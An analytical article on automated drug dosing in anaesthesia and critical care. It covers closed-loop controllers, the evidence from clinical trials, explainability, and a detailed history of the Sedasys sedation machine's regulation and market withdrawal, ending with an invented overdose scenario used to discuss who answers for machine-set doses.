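# Accountability and explainability for machine-generated clinical decisions in anaesthesia and critical care

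## How machines dose and advise in anaesthesia and intensive care

General anaesthesia uses drugs to make a patient reversibly unconscious so that a surgeon can operate. Intensive care is the continuous treatment of people whose lungs, heart or other organs are failing, many of whom are sedated and on a ventilator, a machine that pushes air into the lungs. In both settings, staff take over functions that a healthy body manages unaided. They control consciousness with a hypnotic drug such as propofol, pain with an opioid such as remifentanil, movement with a muscle relaxant such as rocuronium, breathing with the ventilator, and blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels). Software now does part of this work. Some programs only display a number, others recommend a dose, and a few control the drug pump. The patient can neither object to a wrong dose nor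 describe it afterwards, so other people have to notice, explain and correct it, and it is not obvious who those people are when a program has set the dose.

Dosing errors can harm a patient within minutes. Propofol can stop a patient's breathing, and the brain tolerates only a few minutes without oxygen. Propofol also lowers blood pressure. Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, note that even brief periods of low pressure are associated with kidney injury, heart injury and death, though this does not prove that low pressure causes them. Anaesthesia that is too deep can lead to unstable circulation and delirium after the operation, according to Eichhorn (2026), in *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"*; if it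 is too light, the patient may have a surge of stress hormones, move during surgery or remember it, and a patient paralysed with rocuronium cannot move to show that he is awake.

Anaesthetists watch monitors and adjust pumps, among many other tasks, and there are not enough of them. Japan had about 11,700 for some 2.38 million general anaesthetics a year, or roughly 200 each, according to the *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2022), a review of an automated anaesthesia program by PMDA, the Japanese device regulator. The manufacturer, Nihon Kohden, said it built the program because of the shortage. PMDA accepted only part of this argument. An anaesthetist still has to supervise the program, so PMDA thought it unlikely to shorten anyone's working hours.

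### The control loop

A closed-loop system measures the patient, computes a dose, delivers it and then measures again, without a person approving each change. Seger and Cannesson (2020), in *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia*, compare it to cruise control, which measures a car's speed and adjusts engine power to keep it at the driver's chosen setting. The loop consists of a sensor, a controller, an actuator and the patient, who is its least predictable part.

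The usual sensor for depth of anaesthesia is a bispectral index (BIS) monitor, which converts electrical activity recorded by electrodes on the forehead into a number from 0 (a flat trace) to 100 (fully awake). The controller is a program, and the actuator is a syringe pump. The drug takes time to reach the brain, and the monitor takes further time to register the effect, so the controller always works from a slightly old reading. Patients also differ in their sensitivity to the drug, and an elderly person may fall asleep on a much smaller dose of propofol than a young adult.

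The classic controller is proportional-integral:

rate = baseline + Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt

Here e is the measured BIS minus the target, so a positive e means the patient is too lightly anaesthetised. Kp sets how much extra drug the pump gives for each point of current error. The integral adds up the error over time, and Ki sets how much extra drug the pump gives for that total.

In an invented example, a patient has a target BIS of 50 and a baseline propofol rate of 6.0 mg/kg/h. Kp is 0.1 mg/kg/h per BIS point, and Ki is 0.02 mg/kg/h per BIS point per minute. When the surgeon makes an incision, the BIS jumps to 60, stays there for two minutes and then falls steadily back to 50 over the next four.

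| Minutes after incision | BIS | e | Kp·e | Ki·∫e dt | Rate (mg/kg/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 60 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 55 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 6.8 |

The proportional term acts at once and returns to zero when the error does. The integral term keeps the accumulated error, which holds the rate at 6.8 at the end instead of letting it drop back to 6.0, because surgery has raised this patient's need for the drug. If the stimulus then fades and the BIS falls below 50, e becomes negative and both terms lower the rate.

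The formula responds only to the BIS reading, so the calculation above would be the same even if noise from the surgeon's electrocautery (a tool that seals vessels with current) had corrupted that reading. Designers therefore add signal-quality checks, dose limits, alarms and a manual mode. Giri, Firdhos and Vida (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia*, cite a closed-loop system for heart surgery that ran without manual intervention in 80% of cases.

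*Closed-loop control of propofol anaesthesia*, an early trial in 100 patients who were breathing for themselves, used proportional-integral control guided by an index of the brain's response to sounds. The controller set a target concentration of propofol in the blood, from which the system calculated the infusion. Nihon Kohden's AsisTIVA works with the concentration in the brain instead. No sensor measures this, so the program estimates it from a model of how the body distributes and clears the drug. It plots the estimates against the patient's BIS readings, fits a reverse S-shaped curve that it updates as new readings come in, and finds the concentration at which the curve meets the target BIS. It calculates the opioid dose from a second curve, which describes how propofol and remifentanil strengthen each other's effects. A separate loop controls the muscle relaxant.

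Most of the controllers in the trials follow rules that engineers wrote, though reviews often loosely label all these systems artificial intelligence. According to Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?*, machine learning appears only in some prototypes. The difference matters because the maker could publish a written rule and a clinician could check it.

### From display to automatic dosing

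At the lowest degree of automation, the machine only displays information. Masimo's smartSedLine monitor computes an index of brain activity under anaesthesia and leaves every decision to the clinician. It was still awaiting US clearance when Medical Device Developments reported on it in 2026. At the next level, the machine issues alerts. The Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial program, warns the clinician when it estimates that the risk of low blood pressure is above a threshold. *Advancing a Hybrid Decision-Making Model in Anesthesiology* (Duarte-Medrano, Nuño-Lámbarri and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which that threshold was 85%. After a warning, the clinician looks for the cause and chooses the treatment.

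A program can also recommend a dose. The AI Clinician, a research prototype, recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors in sepsis, using reinforcement learning on records of past patients. Displays, alerts and recommendations are all decision support. They leave the loop open, in Seger and Cannesson's terms, and a person has to act on the information. They therefore also depend on that person's attention, which is scarce in a room with many alarms.

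At the next level of automation, the machine adjusts the dose itself. GE's Et Control adjusts the oxygen and anaesthetic gas on an anaesthesia machine breath by breath until the exhaled concentrations match the values the clinician has set, according to *Et Control*, a summary of the device by the FDA, the US regulator. The software responds to gas concentrations, so the anaesthetist must still judge whether the anaesthetic concentration keeps the patient asleep. Et Control has been on sale in Europe since 2010 and was in use in more than 100 countries by the time of its US approval in March 2022, Medical Design Sourcing reported. The US approval was based on a trial with over 200 adults, according to GE Healthcare.

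Hospitals can also buy ventilators with INTELLiVENT-ASV, an automated mode that continuously adjusts settings in response to measurements from the patient, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation Versus Conventional Ventilation on Duration and Quality*.

AsisTIVA adjusts three drugs at once according to the patient's response. It holds the BIS at 45 and, for muscle relaxation, holds the train-of-four count at one, meaning that a muscle twitches once when a device sends four pulses to its nerve. Kawanishi, Yonezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Anesthesia management using ROP-1680 AsisTIVA*, called it the only automated program of its kind to have become practical and commercially viable, and named three Japanese university hospitals certified to use it. Sedasys, an earlier propofol sedation machine with US approval, had left the market. PMDA's conditions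 exclude patients in the worst states of health, pregnant patients and anyone having heart surgery from the intended use, and require an anaesthetist with specific training to watch throughout and be able to take over the pumps at once. Nihon Kohden proposed the name "Robotic Anesthesia Software", but PMDA worried that "robot" suggested a replacement for the anaesthetist, and the product ended up as syringe pump control software "for Assisting Total Intravenous Anesthesia".

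Closed-loop vasopressors are at an earlier stage, with six small randomised trials between 2008 and 2024.

### Time in range and what happens to patients

The most recent pooled analysis for hypnotic drugs, by Felippe and colleagues in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in April 2026, covers 17 trials and 1,898 patients. As Eichhorn summarises it, closed-loop systems kept the BIS within 10 points of target for 17.6% more of the time than clinicians adjusting the drug by hand, or about 20 extra minutes in a two-hour operation. Patients managed by closed-loop systems spent less time too deeply anaesthetised (BIS under 40) and no more time too lightly anaesthetised (BIS over 60). They had their breathing tubes removed 1.7 minutes sooner, on average, and received the same amount of propofol.

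These are good results for a controller, but they only show how well it controls the BIS. The systems adjust doses using the BIS, and the trials then measure their performance by the same index. An anaesthetist working by hand also weighs blood pressure, heart rate and the stage of the operation, and may let the index drift for a reason. Felippe and colleagues conclude that the systems have a superior safety profile. A safer conclusion is that they reduce exposure to a possible cause of delirium. Medical Dialogues goes further and reports no increase in the risk of awareness, but the trials compared time with a BIS over 60. Recall of surgery is rare, and 1,898 patients are far too few to show whether the systems change the risk.

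An older, broader review is less favourable. Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann (2024), in *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, pooled 32 studies of several drugs and found that recovery was 1.3 minutes faster after propofol and 9 minutes faster after muscle relaxants. They judged most of the studies to be at moderate or high risk of bias and rated the certainty of the evidence low or very low for most outcomes.

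The gain in control looks larger for blood pressure, but the evidence is thinner. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues pooled five trials with 176 patients and found that closed-loop vasopressors kept pressure in the target range for 34 percentage points more of the time (95% confidence interval 20 to 47) and cut time in hypotension by 18 points. Spataru and colleagues had earlier estimated that closed-loop noradrenaline reduced time outside the target by 15 points. That is less than half the other estimate for what should be nearly the same quantity, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The trials provide little evidence on harm. The pooled risk ratio for major adverse events was 0.73, with an interval from 0.15 to 3.44, which is compatible with either a large benefit or a tripling of the risk. None of the trials that recorded length of stay in intensive care found a significant difference.

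Only ventilation has a trial large enough to test patient outcomes properly. An earlier meta-analysis of 62 trials and about 5,000 patients, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found that automated weaning shortened time on the ventilator by 1.7 days, but most of those trials were small or came from units where ordinary practice varied. The ACTiVE trial then randomised 1,200 critically ill adults, within an hour of intubation, to INTELLiVENT-ASV or to conventional ventilation under a protocol. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports that the automated group had better-quality ventilation but no more days alive and off the ventilator by day 28, and deaths did not differ. These results do not directly contradict the earlier evidence, because ACTiVE tested automation from the start of ventilation and much of the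 earlier work tested only weaning. They do give reason not to assume that tighter control improves survival. One plausible explanation for the null result is that staff in the comparison group were already following a good protocol, which left less for the machine to improve.

### Who has to answer

A mistake in the Japanese trial of AsisTIVA helps to distinguish three ideas that people often confuse. Before one patient's intubation, staff discovered in time that the remifentanil and rocuronium pumps were in reverse order. Suppose they had missed this, and the patient had been harmed because the program sent each rate to the wrong drug.

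Accountability is the duty to give reasons for a decision, accept judgement on it and put things right. The anaesthetist would have to tell the patient what happened, and the hospital and the manufacturer would have to explain why no check had caught the swap, and then correct the failure. Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame, which depends on what that person knew and could control. An anaesthetist who skipped the set-up check deserves more blame than one who was never trained to do it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. Depending on the law, a hospital or a manufacturer can be liable even if no individual deserves blame.

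Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when harm occurs and nobody had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed. The hospital can still owe the patient an explanation and a remedy.

Daniel Cole, president of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, says in Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management's *Closing the Loop on Perioperative Safety* that "Automation redistributes work; it does not redistribute responsibility." This is roughly right about the anaesthetist's overall duty of care in current practice, but it is too simple as a principle, because supervisors can only answer for what they could see and change. In *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues (2026) give a more careful account, in which the software has no legal autonomy and responsibility depends on the degree of human oversight, the intended use and the jurisdiction.

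### What counts as an explanation

Answering for a dose means giving reasons for it, and there are different things that a manufacturer or a hospital might offer as reasons.

A model is interpretable if a person can follow its actual computation, as with a proportional-integral controller. If an anaesthetist asks why the pump has gone to 7.4 mg/kg/h, the complete answer is a baseline of 6.0, plus 1.0 because the BIS is now ten points above target, plus 0.4 because it has been above target for two minutes. Anyone with the gains and the readings can check the sum.

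Many prediction models in intensive care allow nothing like this. de Lazzaro and colleagues describe one that predicts death in sepsis with XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of a long series of small decision trees. Its developers used SHAP to produce post-hoc explanations, which a separate method generates after the model has made its prediction. SHAP divides the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. For example, it might attribute 12 points of a 40% risk to a high lactate level and 8 points to age (invented figures). This would be useful to a doctor who knows that the lactate result was a laboratory error. But SHAP calculates these shares by averaging over many comparisons in which it withholds one input or another, and they do not retrace the model's steps. They also do not mean that lowering the lactate would lower the risk by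 12 points. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one around a single patient, and the two models may differ.

Disclosing how a system was tested does not involve explaining how its model works internally. PMDA's review of AsisTIVA is a good example. An anaesthetist about to use the program on someone with severe systemic disease (class 3 on the American Society of Anesthesiologists' six-class scale) can read there that the trial's automated group included two such patients. The review also lets outsiders break down the headline result by component. Automated patients had sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation all in range for 87% of the operation, against 65% under manual control. Sedation was in range for 96% against 90% of the time, pain relief for more than 99% in both groups, and muscle relaxation for 91% against 72%. Most of the 22-point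 lead therefore comes from muscle relaxation, which the trial counted as correct only at a train-of-four count of one, the value the program aims for.

The published trial report, *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, also reports that adverse events were significantly less frequent with automation, occurring in 54 patients with it and 60 without. The most common event in PMDA's breakdown was pain from the procedure, in 48 patients with automation and 55 without. The public version of the review blacks out the starting rates, the update intervals and most of the other control values, so readers cannot tell from it why the system gave any particular dose.

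## SEDASYS: a sedation machine and the staff required to watch it

Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson company, designed Sedasys to give propofol during colonoscopy and upper endoscopy (in which a doctor passes a camera down the throat to the stomach) in adults with no disease or only mild disease. The machine, which has since left the US market, worked by rules. FDA's public *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) gives most of its dosing limits and alarm thresholds, the sort of values that PMDA blacked out for AsisTIVA.

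Ethicon wanted Sedasys to let a gastroenterologist's own team give propofol for minimal to moderate sedation, in which the patient is drowsy but still responds to speech or touch. In 2007 about three-quarters of US colonoscopies were done without an anaesthesiologist, according to HealthLeaders. Usually, a nurse instead gave midazolam and an opioid on the gastroenterologist's orders. Propofol wears off much sooner, but its US label, as quoted by the American Society of Anesthesiologists, restricts its use to people trained in general anaesthesia who take no part in the procedure.

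### How the machine limited the dose

The clinician entered a dose rate. The software calculated a loading dose from that rate and the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes and then continued at the entered rate. The initial rate could not exceed 75 µg/kg/min, and the clinician had to wait three minutes between increases so that each had time to take effect.

The size of each increase depended on a test of responsiveness. A recorded voice asked the patient to squeeze a vibrating handset, and the machine timed the response. If the patient could not hear the voice or work the handset, the clinician judged responsiveness instead.

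The machine also measured oxygen saturation, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It would not deliver propofol without an oxygen supply, and it changed both the oxygen and the drug as saturation fell:

| Reading | Oxygen | Propofol |
|---|---|---|
| SpO2 96% or above | 2 L/min, unless the clinician sets more | Continues |
| SpO2 below 96% | 8 L/min | Continues |
| SpO2 92% or below (yellow alarm) | 8 L/min | Pauses, then restarts at a lower rate when the alarm clears |
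| SpO2 88% or below | 12 L/min | Still paused |
| SpO2 85% or below (red alarm) | 12 L/min | Stops until the clinician restarts it |
| Apnoea, meaning no breathing (red alarm) | Set by SpO2, as above | Stops until the clinician restarts it |

SEDASYS did not change the infusion in response to red alarms for blood pressure or heart rate. The doctor had to decide how to respond, because low blood pressure during a colonoscopy may come from a fainting reflex, and cutting the propofol might then be the wrong treatment.

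Sedasys was therefore a closed-loop system only for reducing the dose. It could make reductions automatically, but a person had to request every increase except the loading dose and the restart after a yellow alarm. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, count this restriction among the reasons the device never became popular. It does make the dose easier to account for, since a log of button presses would show who had requested an increase.

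Clinicians could bypass most of these limits with one button. If the patient seemed uncomfortable, they could give an immediate extra dose (a bolus) of 0.25 mg/kg, then had to wait 90 seconds before giving another. For an 80 kg patient, that is 20 mg in about 16 seconds, more than the infusion would deliver in three minutes at its highest starting rate. Egan's *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)* describes the dosing as "by infusion only (no boluses)", which is inconsistent with the FDA file. In the main trial, clinicians gave at least one bolus in 267 of 347 colonoscopies (77%), and boluses made up 27% of the propofol. Only the 90-second wait could block a bolus. If a nurse pressed the button while the patient had low oxygen, was not breathing or had stopped responding, the machine would give a warning and then deliver the drug.

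A person who gives a bolus during a red alarm overrules the machine, which has already stopped the infusion, and is responsible for that dose. Ethicon is responsible for leaving the button live during a red alarm, and the FDA for accepting the design. The design can be defended because a breathing sensor that has slipped out of place can cause a false apnoea alarm, and a patient in pain should not have to wait while someone fixes it. But because staff could give boluses, the trial tested the machine and staff together, and it provides little evidence about how safe the automatic part would be alone. The most useful figure would be how many of the episodes of excessive sedation followed a bolus, but the FDA's summary does not report it.

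### The trial of 1,000 patients

The trial ran at eight sites between March and October 2007. Half the patients, chosen at random, received propofol from Sedasys, and the rest received midazolam with an opioid at their clinic's usual doses. In both groups, the nurses who gave the drugs had no training in general anaesthesia, and the staff knew which treatment each patient was getting. The trial excluded people with sleep apnoea or a body mass index of 35 or more.

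The main outcome was a desaturation score, which combines how far and for how long SpO2 fell below 90%, ignoring dips of 15 seconds or less. A patient who spent 20 seconds at 85% would score roughly 100.

| Outcome | Sedasys | Midazolam and opioid |
|---|---|---|
| Mean desaturation score, colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Mean desaturation score, upper endoscopy | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients with low oxygen, colonoscopy | 18 of 358 (5%) | 56 of 363 (15%) |
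| Patients with apnoea over 30 seconds, colonoscopy | 127 of 358 (35%) | 119 of 363 (33%) |
| Mean recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Patients more deeply sedated than intended | 12 of 496 (2.4%) | 5 of 504 (1.0%) |

The difference in score was significant for colonoscopy (p = 0.004) but not for upper endoscopy (p = 0.315). Two sites had much worse scores than the others in both groups, but the colonoscopy difference remained significant without them. No Sedasys patient had a serious adverse event, and one patient in the comparison group needed bag-mask ventilation.

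About a third of colonoscopy patients in each group stopped breathing for more than 30 seconds, yet far fewer of the Sedasys patients ran low on oxygen. The trial required the comparison clinics to give at least 2 L/min of oxygen, to remove oxygen as a variable. This can only have partly worked, because Sedasys went up to 8 L/min as soon as saturation dipped below 96%. Some of its advantage may come from the extra oxygen rather than better dosing. Patients benefit either way, but this result is weaker evidence about the propofol controller than it looks.

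The results for depth of sedation favoured the comparison group. The difference was 12 patients against 5, which could be due to chance (a chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.08). A regulator can still reasonably worry about it, particularly because five Sedasys patients reached general anaesthesia, compared with one patient in the comparison group. Those figures come from FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), which announced a hearing on the company's later appeal.

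### Refusal and appeal

Ethicon applied for approval in March 2008. In May 2009 a panel of outside advisers voted 8 to 2 in favour, with conditions. They agreed unanimously that one member of the team should do nothing but run the machine and look after the patient's airway. They also had doubts about over-sedation, the small number of sites, the unstandardised comparison group and the choice of an oxygen score as the main outcome.

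The FDA's device centre refused the application anyway, on 26 February 2010. The propofol label restricts the drug to people trained in general anaesthesia, because they can rescue a patient who becomes too deeply sedated. The trial had shown that this sometimes happened to patients on Sedasys, and Ethicon proposed to let people without that training use the machine after a short course. Nobody had tested the course's effect on patients. The device centre wanted to restrict the machine to users with anaesthesia training, which would have removed most of the reason to buy it.

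Ethicon replied that the five episodes of general anaesthesia were brief, that none of those patients had stopped breathing or lost oxygen, and that the safeguards existed to prevent those outcomes. This is reassuring, but five episodes are weak evidence. Even if the true complication rate were 45%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no complications in five episodes. Ethicon also argued that the trial had validated the course, since the investigators took it before they started, but the five episodes occurred in that same trial.

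The two sides also disagreed about what Sedasys should be compared with. The device centre wanted a trial against propofol given by people with anaesthesia training. Ethicon said the right comparison was midazolam and an opioid, because Sedasys would replace those drugs. That was true for many hospitals, but Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015) quotes Paul Bruggeman, who ran the Sedasys business, as saying "There doesn't need to be an anesthesiologist participating anymore". The selling point was a cost of $150 to $200 a case, against anaesthesia fees of up to $2,000. If the company meant to replace anaesthesiologists, it needed the trial the device centre wanted. Its complaint about procedure was stronger. Becker's ASC's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* reports the company's position that the FDA had never suggested such a comparison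 before rejecting the device, and the two had met six times before the first feasibility study.

Anaesthesiologists had lobbied against the machine for years. In a letter to the FDA, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, their society objected to the lack of safety data, the limits of the oxygen and carbon dioxide measurements, and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness. The last objection is hard to dispute, because Sedasys could not open a blocked airway. It could stop the drug, raise the oxygen and, as BioWorld reported, tell the patient to take a deep breath, but an unconscious patient will not obey. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014), in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, added that endoscopy often needs deep sedation, which the machine was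 not meant to provide, and that it might raise costs.

Randy Hickle, the anaesthesiologist who conceived the device, answered in Becker's ASC's *Sedasys Launches Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* that it was meant only for minimal to moderate sedation and responded rapidly to signs of trouble. Egan, also an anaesthesiologist, argued that episodes of deep sedation were rare and had caused no breathing or circulatory complications in the Sedasys group. Both sides had financial interests. Anaesthesiologists stood to lose fees, and Egan had taken consulting fees from Ethicon. Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013) discloses that the trial's principal investigator was a paid consultant to the company.

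Ethicon appealed to the FDA commissioner, only the second company to do so in 20 years, according to FDAnews' *Hamburg Agrees to Hear Appeal of Rejection of Ethicon Device*. The FDA scheduled a hearing before nine independent experts for 14 December 2011. Ethicon withdrew on 28 November, according to the FDA notice cancelling the hearing, so the experts never ruled. The two sides negotiated instead, and the FDA approved the device on 3 May 2013, three years after Europe and Canada.

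### Duties fixed in advance

The FDA accepted that endoscopy teams could give propofol with the machine, but it specified who had to be present and what each person had to do. If a patient stops breathing during a colonoscopy, the machine stops the propofol and sounds a red alarm, and the person giving the sedation, usually a nurse, has to get the patient breathing again. That person must be trained in how propofol works, which patients are at high risk, recognising deepening sedation, reading the carbon dioxide monitor and managing a blocked airway, and must not be helping with the colonoscopy. An anaesthesia professional must also be on site to take over if the first person fails. The FDA expected Ethicon to write this on-site requirement into its contract with every hospital that took the machine.

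If the patient is harmed, an investigator already knows to ask whether the nurse had done the course, whether she was holding the patient's airway or the gastroenterologist's equipment, whether an anaesthesia professional was in the building, and whether the pump stopped when it should have. A particular person or organisation had accepted each of these duties beforehand, which makes a responsibility gap less likely, although a court deciding on compensation could still divide the liability differently.

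The approval order required an anaesthesia professional to be "immediately available", which it defined as on site and able to respond to an emergency. It did not set a response time in minutes or say whether the professional could be anaesthetising someone else. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who chaired the anaesthesiologists' committee on Sedasys, complained in AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys* (2024) that nobody could tell whether the phrase meant in the room, a few minutes away or somewhere in the institution. The requirement also ruled out clinics with no anaesthesia professional. William Landess, a nurse anaesthetist and lawyer, told AORN that some endoscopy centres had wanted to use the machine in place of an anaesthesia provider, which he called "off-label and dangerous".

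Ethicon could get the on-site condition lifted by completing two studies that tested the staff more than the pump. The first was to follow 866 patients and record how the team responded to every low-oxygen alarm. A yellow alarm required someone to assess the patient urgently, and a red alarm required appropriate treatment. One confirmed failure to respond would keep the condition in place. The second was to follow 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthesia professional had to step in and rescue the airway. Ethicon would fail this study if investigators traced one rescue to poor training, or if there were two rescues for any reason. These rules were strict, but sensible because the machine's safety depended on a nurse hearing an alarm and acting on it.

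### Four hospitals and a withdrawal

By May 2015 four US hospitals were using Sedasys. The Americus Times-Recorder's report from ProMedica Toledo Hospital in Ohio shows how much work the machine left for staff. When the patient's oxygen dipped, the machine cut the drug and beeped, and a nurse called out "Hey, Nancy, take a deep breath!" The patient did and the infusion resumed, but the same thing happened minutes later. The reporter thought an anaesthesiologist would probably have tolerated the same readings. The gastroenterologist and two nurses had to watch the patient closely throughout. Cautious thresholds protect patients, but staff who hear frequent trivial alarms can start answering them by habit. The savings came in the recovery room, where patients were ready to leave in 15 minutes and the hospital was considering cutting a nursing shift.

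That same month Ethicon began a recall, which the FDA put in Class 1, its most serious category. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* attributes the recall to disinfecting methods that were not in the instructions and had degraded the plastic of the control unit. PlainRecalls lists 14 affected units. Although the hospitals' cleaning methods caused the damage, Ethicon had to warn every customer and get written confirmation that the warning had arrived.

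In March 2016 Ethicon left the business. In a statement quoted in Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, the company mentioned only a strategy to "prioritize our investments". It denied that safety had played any part. Johnson & Johnson was cutting about 3,000 jobs in its device unit at the time. *Case study*, a US government summary from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, gives the root cause as a lack of market demand and lists the anaesthesiologists' opposition under that heading.

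The way insurers paid for colonoscopies helps explain the lack of demand for Sedasys, even though patients and several hospitals liked the machine. An anaesthesia professional cost $600 to $2,000 a case but billed separately, so the hospital bore little of that cost. The disposable parts for Sedasys cost far less, but the hospital had to cover them from its fixed fee for the procedure, on top of a machine priced at up to $200,000, while the insurer kept the saving. After seeing the extra cost and set-up time, Loma Linda University Medical Center in California stopped using Sedasys for every eligible colonoscopy patient and used it only for those who were hard to sedate. Virginia Mason in Seattle, by contrast, used it in more than 8,000 procedures and reported better efficiency.

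The approval conditions probably weakened the financial case for Sedasys. A hospital had to dedicate one person to sedation and keep an anaesthesia professional on site, and it could use the machine only for two procedures in fairly healthy patients. Landess suspected that most facilities also did not want the liability. Mahmoud and Mason put more emphasis on the design, which they considered too slow for the rapid turnover of upper endoscopy. They also wrote that its limit of moderate sedation left both patients and doctors dissatisfied. In the trial, however, doctors scored their satisfaction at 92 out of 100 with Sedasys and 76 without it, although they were comparing it with midazolam, while many potential buyers were comparing it with an anaesthesiologist. No public evidence suggests that injuries to patients led to the decision.

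FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both required studies as terminated and names the approval holder as Scott Laboratories, in which Egan had disclosed a small stake. The on-site condition was never lifted, and no one has tested whether a trained endoscopy team could safely do without an anaesthesia professional in the building.

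## A faulty brain reading during automated anaesthesia: who answers for it

Sedasys could reduce a patient's propofol dose by itself, but a person had to press a button for almost every increase. A full closed-loop system also raises the dose by itself, so a false reading can cause an overdose without anyone requesting the increase. The case below and its numbers are invented.

A 70 kg patient with heart disease is having abdominal surgery under propofol. A proportional-integral controller is holding her BIS at the target of 50 with a steady rate of 100 µg/kg/min. Its proportional gain (Kp) is 2 µg/kg/min per BIS point, and its integral gain (Ki) is 0.2 µg/kg/min per point per minute. Then electrical noise from the surgeon's equipment makes the monitor read 20 points too high for five minutes.

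| Minutes after noise begins | BIS shown | True BIS | Proportional term | Integral term | Rate (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 140 |
| 2.5 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 150 |
| 5, noise still present | 70 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 160 |
| 5, noise just gone | 50 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 120 |

When the noise ends, the infusion rate is 60 µg/kg/min too high. The proportional term has added 40 µg/kg/min for five minutes, or 200 µg/kg. The integral term has risen from 0 to 20 µg/kg/min, averaging 10, which adds another 50 µg/kg. The extra propofol totals 0.25 mg/kg, or 17.5 mg for this patient. The table assumes that her true BIS stays at 50 throughout. In practice, the extra propofol would start to lower her true BIS within the five minutes, the false reading would fall with it, and the controller would add somewhat less.

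When the noise stops, the proportional term disappears, but the integral term still contains 100 point-minutes of false error (20 points for five minutes), which the formula treats like any other error. Only readings below 50 can cancel it, for example a BIS of 40 for ten minutes. The patient therefore has to become too deeply anaesthetised before the controller compensates for the extra drug.

An extra 0.25 mg/kg spread over five minutes is the same amount as one press of the Sedasys bolus button, and most healthy adults would tolerate it. But suppose this patient's blood pressure falls and stays low for a quarter of an hour, and her heart is injured. Bleeding or the surgery itself could do the same, but assume the overdose was the cause.

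### Safeguards

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives manufacturers recommendations that are not legally binding. It identifies electrocautery interference as a disturbance that designers of automated anaesthesia should consider. It also recommends that they plan how the controller responds to a poor signal, limit the dose and how fast it can change, and provide fallback modes for when the device detects a fault.

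The same arithmetic shows how much some of these measures would have helped:

| Safeguard | Extra propofol during the noise | Excess rate just afterwards (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 mg | 20 |
| Integral term frozen while the signal is poor | 14 mg | 0 |
| Rate capped at 120 µg/kg/min, integral term still running | 7 mg | 20 |
| Noise detected after 30 seconds, pump holds its current rate | 14.7 mg | 2 |
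| Noise detected after 30 seconds, pump returns to its earlier rate and the false error is erased | 1.4 mg | 0 |
| Anaesthetist notices after two minutes and sets the earlier rate by hand | 6.2 mg | 0 |

By the time the software detects the noise, the rate has already jumped to 142, so a fallback mode has to return to a rate from before the fault rather than hold the current one. The cap more than halves the overdose, but the integral term keeps growing while the cap is in force, and the cap would also limit the propofol given to a patient who really was waking up. Stopping the drug altogether, as Sedasys did, is safer in light sedation than in major surgery, where a paralysed patient could wake unnoticed.

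Safeguards like these could in principle make control less tight, but *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* gives some reassurance. It reports that software with added safety mechanisms kept sedation in range 96% of the time, compared with 94% in a previous study, although the two trials are not directly comparable.

### What each party could have known and done

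Philosophers commonly set two conditions for blaming someone, which Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) trace back to Aristotle in *Artificial intelligence in health care*. The person must have had control over the action, unless they lost it through recklessness, and must have understood the action and its likely consequences, unless their ignorance came from negligence. These exceptions matter here because an anaesthetist who did not know that the reading was false may still have been careless in not finding out.

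The anaesthetist sees a BIS of 70 and a pump running at up to 160 µg/kg/min. These seem to confirm each other, since a patient who is waking up needs more propofol, but both depend on the same sensor. She also can't check the BIS by calculating it herself. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) describes BIS monitoring as an opaque output that clinicians act on anyway. She does have other clues that the reading may be wrong. The surgeon is using electrical equipment, and the patient's heart rate and blood pressure have not risen, as they often would in someone waking up. The raw brain trace, if the monitor displays it, may also look obviously wrong.

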